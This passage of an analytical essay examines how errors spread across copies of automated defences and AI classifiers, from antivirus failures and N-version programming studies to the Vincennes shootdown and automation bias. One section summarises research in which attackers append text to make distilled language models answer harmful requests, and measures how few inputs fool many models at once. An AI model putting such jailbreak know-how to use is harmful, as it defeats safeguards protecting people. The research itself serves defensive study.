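Antivirus software and Patriot batteries are most alike in how their errors spread. Patriot batteries share software, just as computers share antivirus signatures, and both defences have to act quickly. Both can also lose the connection needed to receive a correction, as McAfee's customers did when their computers went offline.

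But antivirus errors are probably more uniform than air defence errors. Every copy of a file contains the same bytes, so a signature that matches one copy matches them all. Two friendly jets differ in speed, height and direction, so a badly chosen rule might catch only one of them. A missile battery also has limited range and a limited number of missiles, whereas an antivirus program can quarantine any number of files. The number of computers disabled in 2010 is therefore a poor guide to how many aircraft a similar fault could destroy.

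The base rates differ too. In Iraq in 2003, there was about one Patriot engagement with a missile for every 4,600 friendly flights. Malicious files are far rarer on a typical computer. In a hypothetical example, an antivirus program protects 10 million computers, each with 100,000 clean files, and one computer in 100 also has one malicious file, so the base rate is one in 10 million. The program detects every malicious file and normally misclassifies one clean file in a billion. The table compares a normal day with one on which a bad signature also matches a single system file on 5% of the computers.

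| | Normal day | Day of the bad signature |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files detected | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clean files misclassified | 1,000 | 501,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 17% |
| Share of clean files classified correctly | 99.9999999% | 99.99995% |

An antivirus program's accuracy on clean files can look almost perfect even on a day when its false positives may have disabled half a million computers. Besides counting the files they misclassify, vendors therefore need to consider how many computers have each file and what would happen if it disappeared.

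Vendors can achieve such low error rates because they can collect clean files and test new signatures on them before release. Independent laboratories run similar tests. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2013* (2013) measured false alarms along with detection rates, because false alarms "can sometimes cause as much trouble" as real infections. Air-defence developers can similarly replay recorded radar tracks, but they cannot record in advance every path a friendly aircraft might fly.

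People can usually undo an antivirus error, which is its greatest difference from an error by a missile battery. A quarantined file still exists, and a technician can restore a deleted system file from another computer, so antivirus software can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a missile battery should need. This is less reasonable when the file is a database with no recent backup, or when the computer is in a hospital, where restoring svchost.exe the next day would not help a patient whose treatment could not wait.

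## Whether AI classifiers make the same mistakes

In McAfee's 2010 failure, thousands of computers made the same mistake because they all used the same virus signature. Copies of one AI model would share its mistakes for the same reason. A military could try to avoid this by using several different models, but that works only if the models misclassify different objects.

### The argument about mass fratricide

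Scharre (2016) argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous weapons pose "a novel risk of mass fratricide". These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one, so a faulty weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type run the same software, so they probably have the same fault. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider how much damage all the copies could do together before anyone stopped them.

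Scharre compares several weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but each one can destroy only one radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone could carry several missiles and attack one radar after another. If fifty of these drones carried four missiles each and shared a fault, they could attack up to 200 wrong targets, while fifty Harpies could attack at most 50.

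Copies of the same software have failed together in at least one military case. According to a retired Air Force general whom Scharre cites, the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters failed when the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The fault affected all eight because they ran the same software, though it disabled their systems rather than making them attack anything.

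Scharre thinks people are less uniform than machines, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The record partly supports this. If Riggs's sources are right, one Patriot crew in Iraq held its fire on a false missile track the same night another crew shot down a jet. But in Sicily in 1943, gunners along a whole beachhead fired on friendly transports within minutes, so differences between people don't always prevent a shared mistake.

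In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic makes a similar argument about AI models that identify targets. In his hypothetical example, a model trained mostly on enemy T-72s labels an allied unit's Soviet-designed T-72 tank hostile with 89% confidence, and every system running that model repeats the mistake. Ruzic contrasts this with the Tornado's loss in 2003, which he describes as a failure in a single battery. That contrast is too strong, because other Patriot batteries shared the software that misclassified the Tornado. The article is an opinion piece with no data on how often AI models make such errors.

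Copies of one model clearly share its faults, but it is less obvious that models from different developers would.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers faced this question long before modern AI. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This is supposed to be much more reliable than a single program because separate teams should make different mistakes.

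In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the task with one another.

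Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, which they thought represented about twenty years of unusual events in real use. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

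The researchers' preliminary analysis found every common fault at both universities, so the shared faults were not due to students at one university having had the same lessons. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

Most of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail.

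Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the launch decision. The 1,255 shared failures are therefore not a count of false launches, and they do not show whether the programs tended to fire at harmless objects or to miss threats.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Their conclusion in the original paper was fairly modest, that the method might still work but could be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict.

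### Why independent teams fail together

A year earlier, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained how programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Let d(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. It is near 0 for an easy input and 0.5 for an input that half of all programmers would get wrong.

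Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability d(x) × d(x). To find how often they fail together overall, take the average over all the inputs, written E:

P(both fail) = E[d(x)²] = p² + Var(d(x))

Here p is the average failure rate, E[d(x)], and Var(d(x)) is the variance in difficulty between inputs. Variance cannot be negative, so the two programs fail together with probability at least p². This probability is exactly p², as it would be if the failures were independent, only if every input is equally hard.

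Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input has a 1% chance of causing a failure, two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs. But suppose 98% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the other 2% causes half of all programs to fail. The average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on one input in 200, fifty times as often. Hard inputs have the same effect as the common triggers described earlier, even though nothing is broken and nobody has copied anyone else.

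Adding programs therefore helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a majority vote would need five programs with independent failures to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. With the same average failure rate but a plausible spread of hard inputs, it would need seventeen.

A majority vote can even make an error more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority of three chosen at random will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time. For AI classifiers, a rare type of friendly aircraft that is missing from most training data could be such an input.

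### The same task given to AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and gave each the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on the million random inputs. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

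That is only 3.7 times as many as expected, compared with ten times as many for the human programmers, but this measure counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The paper's figures on pairs and votes imply that 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. Comparing pairs of programs therefore gives a different result.

| | Human programmers, 1986 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
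| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Inputs on which a random pair both failed, on average | 13 | about 57 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 0.5 | about 0.15 |

The AI programs failed less often than the human ones, but two of them chosen at random failed together about four times as often.

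Most of the shared failures came from two of the fifteen conditions in the specification. Both require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language or the coding tool did not prevent this. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different tools and 65% of pairs from the same tool.

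Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful with AI. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one poor program that failed 10,469 times. On the 419 shared inputs, a single program failed 37.5% of the time and a group of three still failed about 31% of the time. Voting removes mistakes that one program makes alone but does little about widely shared ones. An adversary who discovered the 419 inputs would have a strong reason to use them.

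A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used a wider range of tasks and had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was only 24%. Asking the models for more creative solutions made almost no difference.

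The programs' failures matched more closely on extreme inputs, such as the largest one the problem allowed. A battlefield may produce more of these unusual cases than a test does. But the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, so choosing models carefully might reduce the overlap.

Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Later models may well avoid the circle mistake, but Eckhardt and Lee's result would apply to whatever inputs remain hard for them.

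### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
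| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, design. This may be because accurate models already answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining mistakes are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because several good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since people who fall for trick questions tend to choose the same answers too.

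These percentages do not carry over directly to a classifier that only chooses between "threat" and "harmless". If two such classifiers are both wrong about an object, they must have given the same wrong answer. The important figure is therefore how often both are wrong about the same object, which the percentages do not measure. This may also explain why Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern for stronger models, since they measured whether programs failed on the same tests, not whether their wrong outputs matched.

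The same paper describes a hiring simulation that is closer to the military problem. Twenty language models rated job applicants, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates who were rightly rejected. But the result shows how one person can be turned down by every employer even though the employers use different models.

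In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied AI models as traders in a financial market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was correlated between models, and more so for more capable ones. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference to the correlation. Averaging over many models could reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour only by about half, from 0.021 to 0.010. By the measure used earlier for correlated sensors, any number of such models would be worth at most about two independent ones.

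The finding about providers rests on only 21 pairs from seven models, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Together with the larger study of multiple-choice answers, it suggests that buying models from several companies reduces shared errors a little but does not remove them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a likely reason, which is that models from different companies are often trained on overlapping public data, and some descend from the same earlier model.

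Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which all the AI traders used the same model. When the traders had accurate information, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers also tested the effect of giving every trader eight false comments saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The comments told the models to use the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they would follow bad advice. Still, the same false comments misled every trader at once, much as one false report of an approaching raid might mislead every AI system that received it.

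### How many deceptions it takes

An adversary who wants to fool several models needs either one deception that works on most of them or a separate one for each. The usual tests do not distinguish these cases, because they measure how easily an attacker can fool each model individually or how well a single attack works on other models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that does. *Systemic adversarial robustness* is the fewest distinct inputs that together fool a chosen share of a set of models, divided by the number of models:

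systemic adversarial robustness = fewest inputs needed ÷ number of models

A model counts as fooled if at least one of the inputs fools it. The inputs must stay within a set limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel of an image. If no collection of such inputs can fool the chosen share of models, the measure is 1.

Suppose there are 20 models and the attacker wants to fool 85% of them, or 17.

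| What the attacker can find | Inputs needed | Systemic adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One input that fools 17 models | 1 | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 |
| At best, one input that fools ten, another that fools five more and a third that fools two more | 3 | 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 |
| Only inputs that fool one model each | 17 | 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 |

An attacker could fool each of the 20 models in all three cases, so testing each model on its own might give identical scores. If the models controlled air defences, the attacker would need one type of decoy in the first case and seventeen in the last.

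Finding the smallest set of inputs that together fool all the models is too slow when there are many models. Instead, the researchers look for one input that fools as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat the search on the rest. This can miss a smaller set, so the true robustness may be lower than the estimate.

The first experiment used models that recognise handwritten digits. The models in the least diverse set differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Those in the most diverse set also differed in training method and internal design. An attacker needed more distinct inputs to fool a given share of the most diverse set, especially when limited to small changes to the image. The diverse models were also slightly more accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0%, so diversity may not explain the whole difference.

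The researchers then tested *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. They trained 20 of the diverse digit models on labels from a single "teacher" model. Afterwards, an attacker needed noticeably fewer inputs to fool 85% of them, although each model on its own was about as hard to fool as before.

The researchers next tested language models, trying to trick them into answering harmful requests by adding text to the requests. They trained a set of six models and a set of eight on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on text from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed to fool every model in a set, with the systemic adversarial robustness in brackets.

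| Set of models | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 (0.54) | 3.07 (0.51) | 1.73 (0.29) |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 (0.68) | 4.07 (0.51) | 3.82 (0.48) |

Before distillation, the more varied set was harder to fool for its size. Distillation weakened both sets, but the more damaging teacher differed between them, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. In a third set, of ten small language models, the set's robustness at the 85% level fell by 15%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by about 5%. Some of the decline therefore came from the models being individually weaker, but most seems to have come from weaknesses they now shared.

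The attackers in these experiments had full access to the models, which an enemy would rarely have to a military classifier unless it captured one or found a similar model to practise on. The finding about distillation still matters in practice, because if several defence companies used the same large model to label their training images, their classifiers could share weaknesses that testing each one alone would not reveal.

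### Harmless objects taken for threats

None of these studies measured how often different classifiers mistake the same harmless object for a threat. They counted wrong answers, incorrect programs, similar trades or harmful replies. Two classifiers that overlook the same missile have correlated errors, but those errors would not make either of them fire on a friendly aircraft. Models might also make mostly unrelated mistakes about real threats and yet all misclassify the same few friendly aircraft as threats.

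Evaluators could test this directly by showing several classifiers only harmless objects and counting how often two or more label the same one a threat. They could then compare that count with the one expected if the classifiers erred independently, as Knight and Leveson did. They would need many rare and awkward cases, because a test on ordinary aircraft might contain few inputs with a high d(x).

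Scharre describes an older experiment on false positives in which image classifiers labelled patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The experiment does not show how often such errors would happen by accident, or whether an air-defence radar could be fooled in a similar way.

Real defences also have an advantage that the experiments lacked, because a radar observes an object repeatedly as it moves, whereas the models usually had to judge a single input. Later observations may correct a mistaken classification, as the British inquiry expected would have happened with the Tornado if the crew had waited to fire. But a model that has never learned to recognise a particular friendly aircraft may make the same mistake each time.

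### Whether different sensors would help

Text and photographs are a poor substitute for radar echoes or infrared images, and none of the models in these studies had to combine different types of sensor. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning does suggest why such a combination could help. If one classifier uses radar and another uses an infrared camera, they need not find the same objects hard. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be their chances of misclassifying object x, and p₁ and p₂ their average error rates. If nothing else links their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

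P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + Cov(d₁(x), d₂(x))

The last term, the *covariance*, is positive if objects that are hard for one classifier also tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if there is no such tendency and negative if objects hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Ghanem uses the same formula for an AI system that writes software and another that checks it. He also mentions earlier theoretical work showing that deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones.

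Suppose each classifier is wrong half the time on 2% of objects and never wrong on the rest.

| Which objects are hard | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| The same 2% for both | 1 in 200 |
| A separate, unrelated 2% for each | 1 in 10,000 |
| No object is hard for both | 0 |

Combining radar with an infrared camera should help somewhat because they measure different physical properties. A reflector that makes a small decoy look like a large aircraft on radar doesn't make it as hot as one, so the camera may reveal the decoy. To fool both sensors, an adversary would have to imitate two unrelated properties at once. Fog can also block the camera's view while barely affecting the radar. However, battle damage could affect both sensors at once, as the Office of Technology Assessment warned about radar and IFF.

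The software could also remove the benefit of using both a radar and a camera. A single model that combines their data may learn to rely mainly on the radar. Two separate models could make the same mistake if the same person mislabelled the training examples for both.

Different sensors also cannot supply information that the object does not reveal. In Ruzic's example, a radar, a camera and an infrared sensor could all correctly identify the allied tank as a T-72. To tell whose side it was on, the system would need other information, such as a reported position or a coded reply.

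## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

A person watching an automated defence could notice a mistake shared by all its sensors and classifiers only by checking something other than the system's conclusion. The person can also make a mistake in that check when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, even though the information on their screens was correct.

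### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, but it was climbing normally inside its assigned airway. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the seven minutes after takeoff from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

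The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Commanders had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. But ten civilian flights were due to leave the airport that day, and the U.S. Department of Defense lists about one F-14 flight a day in the preceding week. An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was therefore about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14, before accounting for the gun battle or the time of departure.

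The airliner's transponder replied throughout in Mode 3, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But about three minutes into the flight, the operator in charge of identification reported a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100. American intelligence associated that code with Iran's F-14s.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment stayed set to receive replies from the original distance, near the runway. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a parked aircraft could reach the ship and appear to belong to the airliner. If the operator had handled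 several departing flights this way, the same parked aircraft could have made them all look military.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which matched IFF replies with tracks, never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner. Another operator challenged the aircraft again and received only Mode 3. By then people had repeated "F-14" over the ship's internal voice network, and somebody had added the label to the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged this by raising a hand, but the F-14 label remained on the screen.

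### How a climb became a descent

The tactical information coordinator kept the rest of the crew informed of the aircraft's distance and altitude. These reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and was shouting by the end. The U.S. Department of Defense compared the data tapes with what several crew members remembered.

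| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes the crew recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 to 11,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Investigators never fully explained the difference. They thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with distance, which really was falling. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Some of the memories may also have formed later, because 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet.

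Ding's *Machine Failing* describes another theory. The *Vincennes* first listed the airliner as track 4474, but the system later changed its number to 4131 to match the number another ship had given it. The old number then passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received a genuine report of that aircraft's descent.

The official timeline gives this theory some support. One operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the *Vincennes* later reported for the airliner. But that aircraft was 110 miles away, and the U.S. Department of Defense ruled out a mix-up caused by two aircraft having the same number at once. This finding doesn't quite disprove the theory, which requires only that one aircraft took over the number after the other.

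Three other people supported the coordinator's report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If so, their agreement added little evidence, like the Patriot batteries' agreement in 2003.

The captain's main adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of them, but trusted the crew's reports instead. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer told investigators. The crew believed one another when the machine's data contradicted them, which is almost the reverse of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. The U.S. Department of Defense concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information.

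### What others made of the same aircraft

The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was also tracking the airliner. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, based on how close it would come to the *Sides*, an F-14's capability against ships, the lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. Two crew members thought it was a civilian flight, and one witness remembered growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's published timeline includes a warning from the *Sides* to the airliner, but no call to the *Vincennes* to question the F-14 label.

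The captain of the frigate *Sides* may not have recognised an airliner. Some of his reasons would have applied to an F-14 too, and one concerned only the safety of the *Sides*. But his crew had heard the *Vincennes* crew report an F-14 and still reached a safer conclusion. The *Sides* was also outside the gun battle, while the *Vincennes* was turning so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

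Rogers asked the regional commander to agree to the engagement. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data link and could not check what the *Vincennes* reported, so involving another person in the decision added no new evidence about the aircraft.

The errors then reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described the airliner as diving, flying faster than it really was, and outside its normal air corridor.

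### The chance that an operator approves a mistake

Suppose a system in semi-automatic mode has probability p of classifying a friendly target as a threat. Let h be the probability that the operator approves the shot when this happens. For one friendly target, the chance of a wrong engagement is:

P(wrong engagement) = p × h

If the probability p of a false alarm is 0.01 and the operator approves half of the false alarms, the chance of acting on one is 0.005, or one in 200. If the operator approves every false alarm, the chance stays at one in 100, the same as if nobody were checking.

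Let d be the probability that the operator approves a shot at a real threat. If a false track looks exactly like a real one, and the operator has no information besides the display, then the operator cannot treat the two differently. In that case:

h = d

A crew that reliably stops missiles accepts nearly all real alarms (d close to one), so it must also accept nearly all false ones (h close to one). More skill or caution would not change this. To reject half of the false alarms, the crew would have to reject half of the real ones too.

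Other evidence can separate the two. Let s be the probability that the operator uses such evidence to recognise a false alarm in time. If the evidence never makes a real threat look harmless, then:

h = d × (1 − s)

For s to be high, the evidence has to exist and the operator has to look at it in time. If there is an 80% chance that the evidence exists, a 50% chance that the operator then looks at it, and a 50% chance that an operator who looks does so in time, s is only 0.2. The table assumes that d is 0.95 and p is 0.01.

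| Evidence besides the classification | s | h | Wrong engagements per 10,000 friendly targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Available but seldom used in time | 0.2 | 0.76 | 76 |
| Nearly always used in time | 0.9 | 0.095 | about 10 |

Weapons tests often measure d rather than h. Ding cites a congressional audit office's criticism of Aegis trials in which crews could work out roughly when and from where an attack would come. A crew that expects an attack and shoots down the target has shown that it will fire at real threats, but not that it would refuse to fire at an airliner.

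The formula p × h leaves out mistakes like the one on the *Vincennes*, where the crew fired because of its own error. Let g be the probability that a crew fires at a friendly target that the system has not classified as a threat. The total chance is then:

P(wrong engagement) = p × h + (1 − p) × g

In automatic mode, if nobody intervenes, the chance of a wrong engagement is p. A crew therefore reduces the number of wrong engagements only if p(1 − h) is greater than (1 − p)g. With p at 0.001 and h at 0.76, the crew increases that number if it fires at more than about one in 4,200 of the friendly targets that the system got right. If the operator can only approve or reject the system's alarms, g is zero.

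This does not mean Aegis should have made the decision in 1988. Crowe pointed out that it was never designed to identify an aircraft's type. It recorded the airliner's climb and IFF replies correctly, but people still had to interpret both.

### Experiments with identification aids

Some armies have tried a version of IFF for foot soldiers. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply does not prove that the target is an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on how people use such aids.

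Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants use an automated aid to decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulated battlefield. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. They measured each person's *sensitivity* (how well they distinguished enemies from friends) and *response bias* (how ready they were to shoot). They could calculate the ideal response bias from the share of enemies and the payoffs for hits and mistakes, and so see who relied on the aid too much or too little.

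For example, if 80% of the targets that an aid marks "unknown" are enemies, the odds that such a target is an enemy are 4 to 1. If only 67% are, the odds are about 2 to 1. Someone who uses the aid well should therefore need half as much further evidence before shooting in the first case as in the second.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own, but those who were told how reliable it was relied on it more appropriately. Bryant also reports that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it. However, believing it was reliable was only weakly linked to relying on it. Accurately telling operators how reliable a system is may therefore not be enough if something else makes them trust or distrust it.

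A second Canadian experiment varied how the aid was activated and how it displayed its answer. These changes affected people's trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it, so studies that measure only trust may be a poor guide to whether people will shoot. The same caution applies to newer work such as *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), which concerns pilots who direct uncrewed combat aircraft.

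### Trained soldiers, students and the public

Few of these experiments used the people who would operate an air-defence system. The closest are two studies of soldiers on foot. Bryant describes one in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. Each had 48 encounters, and the researchers sometimes warned them of a general threat. The warning did not significantly improve how well they recognised enemies, but it slightly increased how often they mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies. That increase was only marginal, though it fits what happened on the *Vincennes*.

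*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003) is more realistic in one respect, because its 12 military police took part in live-fire scenarios while wearing goggles that reduced their vision. But such a small group can reveal only large effects. Even if none of the 12 made a particular mistake, up to 22% of similar soldiers might be prone to it, at the usual 95% confidence level.

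Experiments with civilians are larger but further from combat. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues tested online volunteers and a smaller number of students. Participants saw images of possible targets and decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and whether to kill. A robot then gave an opinion that was actually random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

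Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, a robot's advice is no better than a coin toss, and the person gives in 60% of the time when they disagree. The person's accuracy then falls to 58%. People checking a machine's decisions can therefore fail to correct its errors and also abandon their own correct answers because of its advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make some of them rely on it too much. This is a guess, because answering a survey involves neither military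 training nor danger.

The way a system presents itself also affects whether people follow it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people an imperfect target-detection aid, presented as either an expert or a novice, that expressed different levels of confidence. People were more willing to follow the aid when it was presented as an expert and expressed high confidence. This is risky with AI classifiers, which can report high confidence about objects they have never learned to recognise.

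### When false alarms teach operators to ignore the system

Too little trust is also dangerous. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both, so people may reject good advice because it comes from somebody else rather than because they particularly dislike machines.

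In the quiet month described earlier, an air-defence system raised about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. A crew that rejected every alarm would be right in about 91% of cases but would let every missile through. A crew that approved 9% of the alarms, matching the share that were real, but could not tell real alarms from false ones would stop about one of the ten missiles and fire at about nine friendly aircraft.

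Operators' distrust of the machine can still prevent disaster when an earlier mistake has exposed a fault. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, a Patriot crew reportedly held fire on 15 false missile tracks. But the same distrust might also have led the crew to hold fire on a real missile.

Telling operators how reliable the system is helps with both problems if the figure is accurate for the situation they face. A long-term average can be badly misleading when a single fault affects many alarms at once. Suppose a system's alarms are right 99% of the time on average, but today a fault has made all of them wrong. An operator who trusts the 99% figure will be more likely to approve a false alarm than one who has never seen it.

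A display that shows the system's current condition would be more useful. In a third Canadian experiment, people distinguished friends from enemies better when an on-screen symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. Bryant reports that they also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display showed both its reliability and its identification of the target. The *Gettysburg*'s new watch had no such warning. But a display can show only the problems the system detects. Nothing in the *Vincennes*'s IFF equipment had broken, so it gave no warning that it was still receiving signals from near the runway.

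### One judgement about a hundred targets

The Canadian experiments described above mostly tested one target at a time. They can help estimate h for an isolated false alarm, but in a mass false positive the operator's decisions are not separate. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to this problem. It studied 60 teams of one person and two software assistants, because many failures of real automation are systematic.

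Suppose a fault makes 100 friendly aircraft look hostile, and the operator has a 50% chance of approving each shot. If the decisions were independent, the operator would approve about 50, and the chance of approving all 100 would be less than one in 10³⁰. But an operator who sees 100 hostile tracks will probably first decide whether a raid is happening. If the operator has a 50% chance of deciding that it is, and approves every shot in that case and none otherwise, the average is still 50, but the chance of approving all 100 is 50%.

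An operator's approvals can be correlated because the operator brings the same training and expectations to each one and sees the same faulty display. The first approval may also make the next seem more justified. In an attack that appears to leave only seconds, the operator can hardly check the fiftieth track as carefully as the first.

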